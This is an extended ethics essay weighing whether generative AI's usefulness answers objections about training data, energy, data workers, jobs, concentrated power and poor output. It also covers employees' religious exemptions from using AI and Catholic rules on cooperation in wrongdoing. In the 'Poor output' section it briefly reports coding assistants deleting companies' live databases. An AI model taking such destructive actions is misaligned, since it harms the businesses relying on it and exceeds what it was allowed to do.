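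An objection to AI can be moral even if better engineering would remove it. The objection to leaded petrol was a moral one, and it lapsed when refiners took the lead out. Admitting that an objection could lapse in this way is awkward only for someone who says that using AI is wrong in all circumstances, not for people who weigh harms against benefits. Bowman is looking for a reason why using AI is always wrong, because he believes that harm always outweighs pleasure and that nobody can add the two up.

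His question is still the right one to ask about each objection, because some weaken as the models improve and others become more serious.

#### Training on people's work without consent

Developers trained their models on much of the public web and on millions of books, mostly without permission. American courts have not settled whether this is legal. In June 2025, two federal judges in California sided with AI companies on whether training on books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but one added that copying books for training would often be illegal. The other held that fair use did not cover pirated books that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had kept in a central library. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle that claim.

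In *On applying ethics to the LLMs and coding assistants situation*, Lee (2026), a software engineer, tries to judge AI by his profession's code of ethics. He points out that a settlement doesn't imply wrongdoing. He also thinks the law is a mess, because a person can buy a paper book and scan it, but converting an e-book to another format may break the licence and even be a crime.

Bowman goes further and asks who is harmed. He finds the objection odd coming from people who download pirated films, and sees nothing ethical about a copyright monopoly that lasts until 70 years after an author's death. Defenders of AI often add that novelists also learn from other people's novels without paying to do so.

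Bowman's reply is a good answer to anyone who objects only that copyright is sacred, but it doesn't answer an illustrator whose pictures helped train a model that clients now use instead of hiring her. She has lost income, which is a harm by Bowman's own standard, and she can object that nobody asked her permission even if she has no opinion on copyright terms. The comparison with novelists is also weaker than it looks, because a young novelist doesn't absorb every book in print and then sell novels to everyone at once for $20 a month.

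Improving the models does not answer this objection, because a better model still gets its training data from the same kind of source and competes more effectively with the people whose work it was trained on. Similarly, the usefulness of the Pernkopf atlas did not change where the bodies came from. Unlike the atlas, though, a new model comes out every few months, and the revenue from one funds the next.

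Bray thinks this objection is the easiest of his three to remove. His model is ASCAP and BMI, American organisations that collect fees from radio stations and concert venues and pass them on to songwriters. He suggests that if an LLM could list the sources behind an answer, their authors could receive a royalty. He notes that Google's search already lists sources next to its AI answers. But those links mostly show which pages the system looked up for that question. Working out which of a billion documents shaped the model during training is much harder, and Bray says that if nobody can do it, ethical use is impossible.

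AI companies could pay artists through a levy like the one Germany has put on recording equipment since the 1960s. Collecting societies divide that money among artists by formula, without knowing which songs anyone copied. But a levy wouldn't let artists refuse the use of their work, so people who call training theft would have to decide whether they want payment or a veto. A licence that artists can decline would satisfy both demands, though it would leave gaps in the models' training data.

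#### Energy

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes the standard figures on data centres' electricity use, for AI and all other purposes. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts this use at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and projects about 950 in 2030, around 3 per cent of world electricity demand. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) gives the agency's latest projection as roughly 1,000. The IEA expects data centres' emissions to reach about 2 per cent of emissions from the world's electricity generation by 2035.

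How much energy a single user adds depends on what she does. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) estimates the electricity used by a short message to a free chatbot, including a share of the electricity used to develop the model. In *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published by The Climate Brink, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather reports measurements of his own use of a coding agent over eight weeks. His estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about two.

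| | Watt-hours |
|---|---|
| A 100-word message to a free chatbot | 0.6 |
| One prompt to Hausfather's coding agent | about 150 |
| Hausfather's average day of agent use | about 3,000 |
| An average American household's day | about 29,000 |

An agent uses so much energy because it calls the model many times for each prompt and processes its own notes again with every call. Even so, a year of Hausfather's heavy use would cause about half the emissions of one return flight between San Francisco and New York, or 2 per cent of an average American's annual emissions.

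Bender and Muldowney regard comparing AI's emissions with those of flights and steaks as a way to dismiss criticism, and people do use the comparison that way. But someone who objects to AI because of its emissions can't ignore how large they are. If she flies twice a year but refuses to ask a chatbot a question for the sake of the climate, the comparison shows that her priorities are in the wrong order.

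The answer to Bowman's question is mixed here. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Total energy use has still risen, because more people use AI and because better models can take on jobs that need hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a chatbot's reply. Improvement has therefore made the industry dirtier even though each task is cleaner. It also increases the benefit of using AI. One scientist in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues wrote that the environmental and social harm "isn't worth the small amount of time they would save me". That reasoning is sensible, but it commits her to reconsidering if the tools start to save her a lot of time.

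Bray, by contrast, could accept the energy use if generative AI failed to catch on much beyond coding and mathematics, because the world might then be able to sustain it. His objection would therefore weaken if AI turned out to be useful to fewer people.

Clean power is a better condition. Hausfather calculates that it would cut his AI emissions by about 90 per cent, and a reader of Bray's essay proposed licensing data centres only if they run on renewable energy. But Ostrovsky reports that data centres now get about 65 per cent of their electricity from non-renewable sources, up from 60 per cent in 2020 and slightly more than the American grid does.

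The worst effects so far are local. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI powered a data centre with gas turbines that reportedly lacked pollution controls, and levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, jumped in nearby neighbourhoods. As with leaded petrol, the pollution harms bystanders, and the remedy is to clean up the product. People have an excellent reason to oppose the turbines, but energy use is a poor reason to refuse a chatbot's help with a letter.

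#### The treatment of data workers

Models learn partly from people who label examples and rate answers. In January 2023 *TIME* magazine reported that Sama, a contractor for OpenAI, paid Kenyan workers between about $1.32 and $2 an hour to read and label descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture, so that OpenAI could filter such material out of ChatGPT. Workers said the job had scarred them. White counted this kind of labour among AI's main harms. Bray treats it as part of the class war, and Bowman does not list it separately.

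Companies usually reply that such jobs pay more than the local alternatives and that nobody has to take them. Both points may be true, and they are a reason not to abolish the work, but they don't justify such low pay or leaving workers without psychological care.

A more capable model will not fix this by itself either. Developers can use AI to do some of the labelling, which spares people the worst material but also takes away their wages. Still, this objection would be cheaper to remove than any other objection to generative AI. According to *TIME*, OpenAI's contracts with Sama came to about $200,000 in total, while the largest technology companies' capital spending passed $400 billion in 2025. Better pay and support for data workers everywhere would cost far more than doubling those contracts, but hardly enough to threaten the technology. The objection is therefore damning about how companies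 have behaved, but it gives no reason to think that generative AI has to depend on mistreating people.

#### Lost jobs

Bray says hundreds of thousands of layoffs are savaging his profession. Bowman doubted in March that AI was to blame, since an executive who is cutting staff would rather credit AI than admit to a bad year. Careful evidence is limited and already somewhat old. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other workers. If that pattern holds, beginners suffer first. Bray wonders how anyone will develop good judgement once AI does all the easy work beginners used to learn from.

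Some of Bowman's scepticism rested on his belief that models produce poor work, and that part weakens as models improve. But a translation program threatens translators only if it translates well, so the benefit and the harm have the same cause, as they did with the Amish telephone. For the objection that AI threatens translators, the answer to Bowman's question is that improvement makes the harm worse.

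Defenders reply that earlier technologies did the same. Tractors put most farm workers out of a job, and hardly anyone wants to go back to hoeing by hand. Customers gain from cheaper translations, and a translator has no permanent right to their business. This is a strong reply to the claim that employers wrong their staff whenever they buy a better tool, but a weaker one to concerns about who bears the losses. Cheaper translations for other people don't compensate a 55-year-old translator who loses her living, though a government could tax the gains and give her a share.

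Bray's whole class-war objection therefore depends on political conditions, which no AI company can change by improving its product. He imagines a shift towards Scandinavian-style social democracy, in which losing a job to a machine would be much less of a disaster.

White also wonders whether she should let AI proofread her newsletter when she could pay a person, even though she had never intended to hire one. If she really never would have, she takes no work from a proofreader by using AI. The objection that AI replaces workers applies to a publisher that fires its proofreaders, but it shouldn't be extended to everyone who uses AI to check their spelling.

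#### Concentrated power

Bowman accepts only the argument that the AI industry is gathering power at other people's expense. A few companies own the most useful models, and they can replace skilled workers with them, push AI into web searches and customer service whether or not customers want it, and take scarce water for their data centres. He thinks most of the other objections make more sense as complaints about this power. The IEA expects the largest technology companies' capital spending to grow by another 75 per cent in 2026, to about $700 billion on its figures, and five of them now spend more than the world invests in oil and gas production.

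Defenders say that AI also gives power to ordinary people, for instance by letting a shopkeeper build a website that she could never have paid a programmer to make. Bowman calls this madness, because he thinks people need the relevant skills to use the models at all and have to get the models from the industry. The first reason is getting weaker as the models need less supervision. The second still holds, since a company can charge the shopkeeper more or close her account.

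Better models strengthen this objection if only a handful of companies can build them, but might weaken it if the ability spreads. Bowman has no qualms about models that run on a person's own computer, but he found the ones he tried little more than toys. The best downloadable models are now only months behind the best closed ones, although they need hardware that few people own.

Bray had considered another way out, which was for the public to share the cost of building large open models. He dropped it on reading that 80 to 90 per cent of the energy goes into running models and not into training them, so that sharing the training would save little. That is a reason to doubt the plan as a cure for energy use. As a cure for concentrated power it still looks promising, and he needn't have thrown it out. (Whether one person's subscription gives the industry any power is a separate question.)

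#### Poor output

For generative AI, the answer to Bowman's question is mostly yes. In the summer of 2025, O'Brien and colleagues asked scientists who did not regularly use AI for programming to explain why, and 210 replied. Forty-one said it saved no time, 40 said it was inaccurate, and 45 gave ethical reasons, with some people giving several reasons. Someone who complained only about bugs in 2025 has reason to try again, and has no remaining objection if the results are now good. Better results would not give the same reason to reconsider to someone who wrote that "the training of AI is basically theft".

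Bad output can also hurt people who never chose to use AI. Lee mentions coding assistants that have deleted companies' live databases. Better models should do this less often, though people may check the output less as a result.

Some complaints about slop, however, would remain even if its quality improved. White complained in 2024 that generated junk was filling online shops and search results, and she blamed its quantity and speed, since junk itself was nothing new. A reader who faces ten thousand new generated novels is not much better off if they are all competent. Improvement clearly makes deliberate deception worse, because a faked photograph does more damage when nobody can tell it is fake. Lee thinks the clearest harm from AI is in computer security, where it seems to have helped attackers much more than defenders.

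Bowman would blame the person who publishes the junk or sends the fake, and he is right that software doesn't decide to deceive anyone. That settles who is at fault, but an online shop can't shame a million anonymous sellers into restraint, so it needs rules about what they may post.

### Whether "useful" is already a moral word

So far, usefulness has meant helping people do what they want to do. White looked at what AI does well, such as meeting summaries, routine reports and padded emails, and asked, "do we even want to be doing these things?" This definition seems to leave out that question. She suggests that it is strange to praise a machine for writing reports faster if nobody should be writing them.

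Suppose a manager demands a weekly report that nobody reads, and an employee saves three hours by having AI write it. The tool is useful to her because she can't cancel the report and her next best option was to write it herself. It is much less useful to the manager, who could have saved the same three hours by no longer asking for the report. White's question is a good one for him because it shows that "compared with the next best way" should include not doing the task at all, for anyone with the authority to drop it. So far, this requires no moral judgement, only a comparison that includes all the options.

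Individual aims matter in a similar way. Bray would like a computer to write his tests but not the program they test, because he enjoys writing the program. Another 45 of the scientists in the survey worried that AI would stop them from learning to program for themselves. O'Brien and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers concluded that using an AI assistant impaired programmers' understanding of code without making them much faster on average. If a student wants to learn, a tool that does her exercises perfectly is worse than useless. Bowman now counts this as a harm to the user, and better models may well increase it. But we can still establish without any moral theory that the tool defeats the student's purpose.

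Critics make a value judgement when they say that an aim is not worth having, even though the user has thought about it and wants it. A marketing firm may sincerely want to send a million personalised emails. AI is useful to the firm, and a critic who calls the result useless means that the world doesn't need the emails. She may well be right, but her claim is about what is good overall, and she would do better to say so, because the firm can refute "useless" by showing its sales figures.

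Masley's puzzled reader is an extreme case, assuming that a thing that shouldn't exist can't be useful. If critics use the word that way, "AI is useless" only repeats that AI is bad, so they can't offer it as a further reason for thinking so.

Usefulness is hard to separate from ethics in one case, when people try to add up the benefits of generative AI. Anyone who claims that it does more good than harm has to decide whether a million marketing emails count as a benefit, and anyone who measures the industry's value by its revenue has already assumed that they do.

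### Reasons to use it

Critics tend to treat usefulness as a possible excuse for using the technology, but defenders point out that it can also be a reason not to refuse it. Lee argues that a sustainability plan, or even a moratorium until companies have one, would deal with the energy problem, whereas giving up the technology altogether would deprive society of all its benefits.

Some of those benefits go to people other than the user. White mentions a speaker who uses AI to subtitle her recorded talks. If she gave it up on principle and had no time to type the subtitles herself, her deaf viewers would lose them. Bray's refusal is easier to admire partly because he will write the boring tests himself.

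Bender and Muldowney are wary of this argument. They say that a real need doesn't show that AI meets it, and that companies like to point to disabled or poor people when they have something to sell. They also warn against crediting chatbots with the achievements of different software. For example, the IEA estimates that AI could save 3 per cent of the world's energy consumption by 2035, but Ostrovsky notes that many such savings would come from older kinds of machine learning. These objections are reasons to check each claimed benefit, but they don't rebut a benefit that turns out to be real.

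Suppose a hospital pharmacist finds in a careful trial that a language model catches dangerous prescriptions that she and her colleagues miss. The electricity it uses is trivial compared with a patient's life, and nobody loses a job. She may still think that the company behind the model should have paid the people who wrote the medical textbooks it was trained on. But it is hard to believe that she should let a patient take the wrong drug because those writers haven't been paid. She can use the model and also sign a petition for their payment. If the same model only polished the hospital's press releases, its benefits would weigh far less against the writers' complaint.

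## Workers who decline to use AI: what one person's use contributes

Erin Maus writes software for a large tech-entertainment company in North Carolina. In April 2026 she asked her employer to excuse her from using AI because it conflicted with her religion. She belongs to the Unitarian Universalists, a denomination with no fixed creed. She consulted an employment lawyer and her local minister to help make her case, according to Religion Clause's *Will Next Battles for Religious Accommodation Be Objections To AI?* (2026). Corporate Compliance Insights reports that she objected on ethical and environmental grounds and appealed to her church's teaching that every person has inherent worth. Her employer agreed in mid-May. She told Business Insider, in an interview that Futurism quotes, "I'm writing my code and reviewing my code by hand."

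David Durman, who helps researchers at the University of Kentucky apply for grants, read David Hume as a teenager and has been a Humanist for 30 years (Osmonbekov, 2026, *As bosses push workers to use AI*). He describes Humanism as a system of belief without a god, centred on human well-being and flourishing. Nobody had ordered him to use AI, but colleagues and managers kept suggesting it, and he wanted an exemption before the suggestions became a requirement. After hearing about Maus, he contacted the American Humanist Association, whose lawyer helped him write to the university in August. The university granted the exemption on 25 September.

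Durman's exemption covers only his own use of AI. He may still have to attend meetings that involve AI, work with colleagues who use it and submit documents through websites that run on it, according to Mollman's *Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?* (2026). The university can also review the arrangement as technology and jobs change, its spokesperson says in Slashdot's *Religious Exemption from Using AI in Workplace Granted to Humanist* (2026).

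In a statement that appears in *Atheist wins “religious exemption” to get out of using AI at work* (Mehta, 2026), Durman objects to AI's effects on his own mind and on other people. He believes that "our capacity to think and reason for ourselves is worth protecting", and that handing decisions to a machine wears it away. The harms to others that he cites are lost livelihoods, environmental damage and the theft of creative work.

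If AI weakens the judgement of people who rely on it, Durman protects his own by not using it, whatever his colleagues do. But illustrators will lose just as much work, and the data centres will keep running.

Even the first reason is open to question. Nugent (2026) suggests in *The right to not use AI at work* that Durman could read what the AI produces and apply his own judgement to it, which would leave him responsible for the result. Nugent seems right about responsibility, but Durman also told TechCrunch that people become moral actors through "the active application of our minds", and approving a paragraph written by AI usually involves less thought than writing one.

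### What the law weighs

Neither case sets a legal precedent, because both employers agreed and no court had to rule. FordHarrison's *Employers Should Prepare for Religious Objections to Workplace AI Use* notes that no American appeals court has directly addressed such a request.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires employers to reasonably accommodate workers' religious beliefs and practices unless that would cause "undue hardship on the conduct of the employer's business". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces it, counts sincere moral and ethical beliefs as religious even if they involve no god or the worker's church doesn't share them. It does not count political or economic views, or personal preferences. Durman's objections about jobs and carbon might have failed on their own, since many people hold them as political views.

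For decades, lower courts read the Supreme Court's *Hardison* decision as excusing employers from any religious accommodation that imposed more than a trivial cost, according to OCWR's *Religious Accommodations Brown Bag Outline* (2026). The Court rejected that reading in 2023, in a case brought by Gerald Groff, a mail carrier who would not deliver Amazon parcels on Sundays. To refuse an accommodation, an employer now has to show "substantial increased costs in relation to the conduct of its particular business".

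So a court would ask whether Durman is sincere and how much of a burden excusing him would place on the university. It would not judge whether AI is good or bad, or weigh his conscience against the university's convenience. A worker can win with a belief that almost nobody shares. National Law Review's *The Mark of the Bot* (2026) describes an earlier case in which a worker who objected to a workplace technology won nearly $600,000. The worker, a West Virginia coal miner named Beverly Butcher, thought that a hand scanner for recording attendance was connected with the Mark of the Beast in the Book of Revelation. The scanner worked well, but the company had already let two men with injured hands type in a number instead, so it could hardly claim that doing the same for Butcher was a hardship.

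The law takes account of AI's usefulness through the employer's costs of excusing a worker from using it. Stinson's *AI and the Workplace* counts a measurable loss of productivity among these costs, and HR Brew's *After Pope Leo XVI weighed in on AI* quotes a warning that "accommodating doesn't mean accepting lower productivity standards". Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern* adds that an engineer may be harder to excuse than someone who uses AI only occasionally, and that employers may find hardship easier to prove as AI takes on more tasks.

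Maus says she finishes her work as fast as a colleague who uses AI, and that AI "doesn't really seem to be this game changer". She could be wrong, since she is comparing herself with one colleague, and the programmers METR studied in 2025 badly misjudged their own speed. Her moral objection doesn't depend on whether she is right, but her exemption may. If AI comes to make her colleagues three times as fast, her employer will have a much better case for claiming hardship, even though her reasons for refusing will be the same as they were in April.

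### The argument that one user changes nothing

Even if Durman is right that generative AI is bad overall, it doesn't follow that he must stop using it. According to Microsoft, its software already covers all of the University of Kentucky's 38,000 students and 33,000 employees. The university presumably pays about the same whether or not Durman uses it, and no artist would regain a lost commission if he stopped. If his use makes no difference to anyone, it is hard to see whom he would wrong.

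Every prompt uses a little more electricity, so one person's use does contribute to that harm. But most of the other harms come from large decisions, such as whether to build a data centre or lay off a department, and nobody makes those decisions because of one customer.

#### A small chance of a large effect

The usual reply is that some customer's purchase has to make the difference. In an invented example, an AI company builds one more data centre for every 100,000 subscribers, and each data centre does $30 million of damage to the health of people living nearby. The average subscriber gains $200 after paying for the subscription, so 100,000 subscribers gain $20 million. Each data centre therefore does $10 million more harm than good.

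Most subscribers change nothing by joining. But one of them is the hundred-thousandth, and triggers the whole project. A woman who has no idea where the count stands has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being that person:

Expected harm = 1/100,000 × $30,000,000 = $300

That is more than the $200 she gains. In general, if it takes n customers to trigger a harm, each has a 1 in n chance of triggering all of it, so the expected harm from each is the total divided by n. If a product does more harm than good overall, the average customer's purchase can therefore be expected to do so too. A purchase by someone who gets $1,000 of value from the product might still be worth the expected harm, at least for people who think that benefits to one person can make up for harm to another.

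Campaigners have long used this kind of arithmetic. In 1791 the English pamphleteer William Fox urged people to give up sugar grown by slaves in the West Indies. He calculated that a family that normally used five pounds of sugar a week could save one person from slavery or murder by abstaining for 21 months. Fox divided the deaths by the amount of sugar, assuming that planters bought slaves in proportion to their sales.

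That assumption is the argument's weak point. The philosopher Mark Budolfson has argued that real supply chains have enough slack to absorb small changes in demand before they reach anyone who makes decisions. An AI company that has ordered its data centres two years ahead won't cancel one because it is 50 subscribers short. If the woman's real chance of changing the decision is 1 in 10 million, the expected harm falls from $300 to $3, and she should subscribe.

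A company with slack ignores small changes most of the time, but it must then react more sharply when it does react. A customer can use the smaller number only with some reason to think that the company is far from that point. Most customers of most AI companies don't know whether the right figure is $300 or $3.

#### Subscriptions and praise

Bowman thinks the concentration of power is the only sound objection to generative AI, but he doubts that subscriptions matter at all. He argues that investors and lenders keep the industry going and that most subscriptions seem to lose it money. He thinks the industry would have as much power as it has now even if everyone on earth boycotted it. The sums involved partly support his view. A $20 monthly subscription comes to $240 a year, about one three-billionth of the $700 billion that the largest technology companies expect to invest in 2026.

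In his view, uncritical support gives the industry power, whether it comes from journalists who repeat its claims, people who use its products without question, or managers who deploy them widely. This view is useful because it recognizes that some users contribute more than others. An administrator who buys AI for a campus of 71,000 people has contributed far more than any one of them will by typing a question.

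But Bowman overstates his case. Investors put up the money because they expect people to use the product, and a worldwide boycott would surely change their minds. In a note he added later, he concedes that mere use may supply figures that keep investors interested, and calls this "pretty compelling". This concession weakens his position more than he admits, because he holds that an act that causes harm is unethical however small the harm, and that pleasure can't make up for it. Someone who weighs harms against benefits could dismiss a few extra clicks in a company's statistics, but on Bowman's principles they would be enough to make ordinary use wrong.

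In practice he has spent $10 on the technology, for experiments, and otherwise uses models that his university provides free, partly so that he can teach people about them. He also thinks a boycott can change minds by starting conversations, and that this probably has more effect than the lost fees.

Maus's refusal cost the AI companies almost nothing, but Business Insider wrote about it. Durman read about it and asked for the same thing, and newspapers then wrote about him. The Humanists are now inviting other workers to get in touch. If individual refusal has an effect, it is more likely to come from publicity that prompts others to refuse than from a lost subscription, and a refusal that nobody hears about will lack most of that effect.

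#### Whether a boycott could succeed

In *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, Alice Cecile (2026), a programmer and environmentalist, addresses people who hate AI and agrees with most of their criticisms. She thinks it makes surveillance easier, threatens the livelihoods of enormous numbers of people, exploits creators and produces carbon emissions the world can't sustain. She calls the urge to refuse it laudable and thinks boycotts might help. But she argues that "we cannot boycott it out of existence", any more than we can uninvent it, and that even regulation can barely touch it.

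There are good reasons to agree with her. The people most willing to give up AI are mostly those who get the least from it, so the industry loses its least valuable customers and keeps the programmers who can't bear to work without it. People can also keep running models they have already downloaded, even if every AI company closes.

A boycott can achieve something without ending the trade it targets. The campaigner Thomas Clarkson estimated that about 300,000 people in Britain gave up West Indian sugar in the early 1790s. The boycott didn't ruin the planters, and the slave trade continued until Parliament abolished it in 1807. But the boycott gave people who couldn't vote, including nearly all women, a way to act against slavery every day, and it kept the issue in public discussion until Parliament acted. People boycotting AI could also demand much less than abolition. For example, they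 could demand decent pay for data workers, which the companies could easily afford, and switch to a rival that provided it.

Cecile's argument is about what will work, so it doesn't show that anyone should use AI. She writes that people must adapt to AI even if they don't need to adopt it, and Durman could accept that and still want his exemption.

#### Doing harm together

Another reply to the lone user is that her use can be wrong even if it makes no difference by itself. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each used to put one victim in agony by turning a dial a thousand times. Now each presses a button that turns the dials of all thousand victims by a single notch. The victims are in the same agony as before, but nobody can feel a single notch, so no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concluded that an act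 can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it does no perceptible harm by itself.

It is very hard to believe that these torturers do nothing wrong. It is less clear whether AI users resemble them. The torturers all do the same thing, and no good comes of it, while AI users include a man who posts 500 fake reviews and a woman who asks what her mother's prescription means. If all users count as one group, she shares responsibility for a harm to which he contributed far more. If they count as separate groups, somebody has to decide how finely to divide them, and users will always be tempted to put themselves in a group that does no harm.

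Sharing responsibility for a harm also doesn't settle what a person should do about it. A torturer should stop pressing the button, but a student in a collective trap might do more good by campaigning for everyone to quit together than by quitting alone. An AI user could likewise meet her share of the responsibility by supporting a law on training data while still using the chatbot.

#### George and the laboratory

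The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that this counting leaves something out. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) he described George, a chemist who has just finished his doctorate and can't find a job. George's health is poor, his wife has to work to support them, and their small children suffer for it. An older colleague offers him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The colleague answers that the research will continue anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples, who will probably push the work along faster.

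On a simple count of consequences, George should obviously take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. Williams objected to the "obviously". He thought that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do, as opposed to what other people will do if we don't. George has built his life around certain commitments, and Williams thought it absurd to expect him to drop them whenever doing so would have better consequences. He saw that expectation as an attack on George's integrity, by which he meant the connection between a person's actions and the convictions that make him who he is.

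Durman similarly writes that his beliefs require him to "take personal responsibility for the morality of my actions". Mehta reports that a spokesperson for the Humanists compared Durman's case to conscientious objection in wartime. Few people think a pacifist's objection fails because the army has plenty of other soldiers. Governments have excused pacifists from fighting without conceding that the war was wrong.

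Acting with integrity doesn't show that a conviction is correct, however. Butcher acted with integrity over the hand scanner, and so, no doubt, do many people who campaign against Golden Rice. A colleague of Durman's might believe just as deeply that it is wrong to refuse a tool that gets medical research funded sooner, a possibility that Nugent raises. The argument from integrity gives each of them a reason to follow his own conscience, but not the other's.

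Acting with integrity can also harm other people. George's children will suffer because of his refusal, though they never held any views on chemical weapons. Neither Maus nor Durman seems to have faced such a choice, because both apparently do their jobs well without AI. Their refusals would be harder to make and to judge if a grant for cancer research failed because Durman missed an error that a machine would have caught.

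### Cooperation in wrongdoing

Williams gave no rules for deciding when a person is too closely involved in somebody else's wrong. Catholic theologians have worked on such rules for centuries, because believers had to live and trade with people who did things that the Church condemned. Their main distinctions can be explained with a burglary:

- **Formal cooperation** means helping while sharing the wrongdoer's aim. A shop assistant gives a burglar the alarm code because he wants the shop robbed. The Church never allows this.
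- **Material cooperation** means helping without sharing the aim. A taxi driver suspects what his passenger is up to, but only wants the fare. The Church allows this in some circumstances.
- Material cooperation can be **near or remote**, depending on how closely the help is connected to the wrong. The driver who waits outside the shop is near, and the woman who sold him petrol that morning is remote.
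- It can also be **passive**, when somebody fails to denounce or obstruct a wrong that she had a duty to oppose.

Someone who cooperates materially in a wrong needs a good enough reason, and the reason has to be stronger when the help is closer to the wrong or the wrong is more serious.

#### The vaccines

The best-known modern test of these rules involves vaccines. Viruses grow only in living cells, and manufacturers grow several of the viruses they need in cells descended from aborted fetuses. The cell line WI-38 comes from the lung of a fetus aborted in Sweden in 1962, and MRC-5 comes from a fetus aborted in Britain in 1966. Neither woman had her abortion to supply the cells, and laboratories froze enough of them that maintaining the lines has required no further abortions. The Catholic Church regards abortion as the killing of an innocent person. In 2003 Debra Vinnedge, who ran a campaign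 group in Florida, asked the Vatican whether Catholic parents could allow their children to receive these vaccines.

The Pontifical Academy for Life, which advises the pope on medical ethics, judged in June 2005 that parents who use the vaccines cooperate only very remotely in the original abortions and don't share the aims of those involved. It found that parents are more closely connected to the marketing of the vaccines, and that health authorities are more deeply involved than parents. It said parents should choose another vaccine if one exists. Otherwise, they may use these vaccines for the time being if refusing would seriously endanger their children or the wider population.

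The academy was particularly concerned about rubella, which is usually mild in children but can kill or badly damage a fetus if a pregnant woman catches it. The academy warned that parents who refused the vaccine might share responsibility for such harm. So refusing does not necessarily free someone from blame, even if they think the vaccine has a terrible origin.

Along with the permission, the academy gave parents and doctors a duty to push governments and manufacturers for vaccines without this history, through letters, associations and the press. It called the choice between conscience and a child's health unjust and wanted it to end as soon as possible.

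The question arose again with the Covid-19 vaccines. AstraZeneca grew its vaccine in HEK293, a cell line that began with fetal kidney cells in the Netherlands in the early 1970s, while Pfizer and Moderna used the line only for testing. In December 2020 the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, the Vatican's office for doctrine, ruled that Catholics could accept such vaccines when none free of ethical objections was available. It described the cooperation as passive, material and remote, and held that the duty to avoid it lapses when there is a grave danger, such as a serious disease that nothing else can contain. The Congregation added that using the vaccines must not imply approval of abortion. It also said that vaccination should as a rule be voluntary, but that those who refuse for reasons of conscience must do their utmost to avoid infecting others.

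American employers soon faced such refusals. Littler, a law firm, describes a worker, Diaz, who asked to be excused from her employer's vaccine requirement because she believed her religion forbade a vaccine made with aborted fetal cells. The trial court ruled against her, but an appeals court revived her claim in 2025. Title VII protects her own sincere belief, not her church's, so the Vatican's view did not settle the matter.

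#### Where usefulness comes in

These vaccines have been extremely useful. In 2017 S. Jay Olshansky and Leonard Hayflick estimated that vaccines connected with WI-38 had prevented about 10.3 million deaths worldwide. Hayflick created WI-38, so he was not a neutral judge. The total also includes diseases such as polio, for which manufacturers could grow vaccines in monkey cells instead, so the benefit over the next best vaccine must be smaller. The analytics company Airfinity estimated that AstraZeneca's vaccine saved 6.3 million lives in its first year, though some of those people would presumably have got another vaccine later.

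The Vatican did not argue that a vaccine that saves millions of lives must be permissible. A Catholic who follows its reasoning has to ask several questions, and usefulness bears on only one of them:

1. Do I share the wrongdoer's aim?
2. How close is my contribution to the wrong?
3. Is there a serious need that nothing else can meet?
4. Am I making my objection known and pressing for a substitute?

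If she shares the aim, her cooperation is impermissible no matter how many lives it saves. If an equally good vaccine with a clean history is available, the lives saved don't count in favour of the tainted one, because the other would save them too. Using the tainted vaccine is permissible only if it is useful and meets a serious need, so being slightly more convenient wouldn't be enough.

Calling this cooperation is puzzling, because nobody vaccinated in 2021 could help bring about an abortion in 1962, just as no surgeon today can help execute the people in the Pernkopf atlas. In 2000 the theologian Cathleen Kaveny proposed a separate name, appropriation, for using the results of someone else's wrong. The danger in cooperation is that a person helps the wrong along, while the danger in appropriation is that she gets used to it because she benefits from it. Appropriation fits the vaccines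 better and explains why the Vatican cared so much about protest.

#### The bishops who disagreed

Nine days before the 2020 ruling, Bishop Athanasius Schneider of Kazakhstan and four other churchmen, including a cardinal, published a statement against the vaccines. They accepted that remote material cooperation can be excused in ordinary cases, such as paying taxes or buying goods made by slaves, but held that abortion is so monstrous that a Catholic who knows of the vaccines' link to it must refuse any connection, however distant. They also thought that accepting the vaccines would weaken the Church's opposition to abortion when it most needed to be clear.

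The comparison with slavery is awkward for them. Buying goods made by slaves pays the slave owner and gives him a reason to continue, whereas using a dose of rubella vaccine pays no one for the abortion in Sweden. If a very grave wrong taints everything connected with it, slavery should too. Their rule would also forbid the vaccine even if refusing it meant that another woman's baby was born deaf.

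Their worry about complacency is better supported. The academy gave permission in 2005 as a temporary measure, until someone produced a substitute, and on the condition that users protest. More than twenty years later, Merck still grows the rubella part of its American measles, mumps and rubella vaccine in WI-38. Most Catholic parents have surely used the vaccine without writing to anyone to object. People can easily accept such a permission and forget its condition, and manufacturers have little reason to spend money on replacing a product that people will buy anyway.

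#### Applying the rules to AI

The same questions apply to people who object to how companies trained their models. A person who asks a chatbot to tidy up a grant application doesn't share any aim of depriving writers of their pay, and her contribution is remote. It is worse than a parent's in one respect, because the companies are still gathering data, and today's fees and user numbers help to pay for the next model. But using someone's novel without permission is a much smaller wrong than killing, so a much smaller need could excuse contributing to it. The theologians' rules don't settle how much smaller, because that depends on how badly the companies have treated the writers, which nobody can find out by testing the chatbot.

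A better model makes the third question easier to answer for more people, since it meets needs that nothing else does. But if another company offered an equally good chatbot trained only on work whose authors had agreed to license it, at a price the user could afford, she would no longer have a serious need for the first one, even though it would be as useful to her as before.

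## What the cases share and where they differ

As a chatbot improves, it meets more needs that nothing else meets, which makes using it easier to justify under the Catholic rules on cooperation. The same improvement makes things worse for a translator who fears for her living. It doesn't affect a novelist's objection that nobody asked her before training a model on her books.

One way to sort the objections from all the cases is to ask what happens to each of them as the technology becomes more useful. There are four possible answers:

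1. A large enough benefit outweighs the objection.
2. Serious need overcomes it if nothing else would meet the need, but convenience doesn't.
3. It stays as it was, whatever the benefit.
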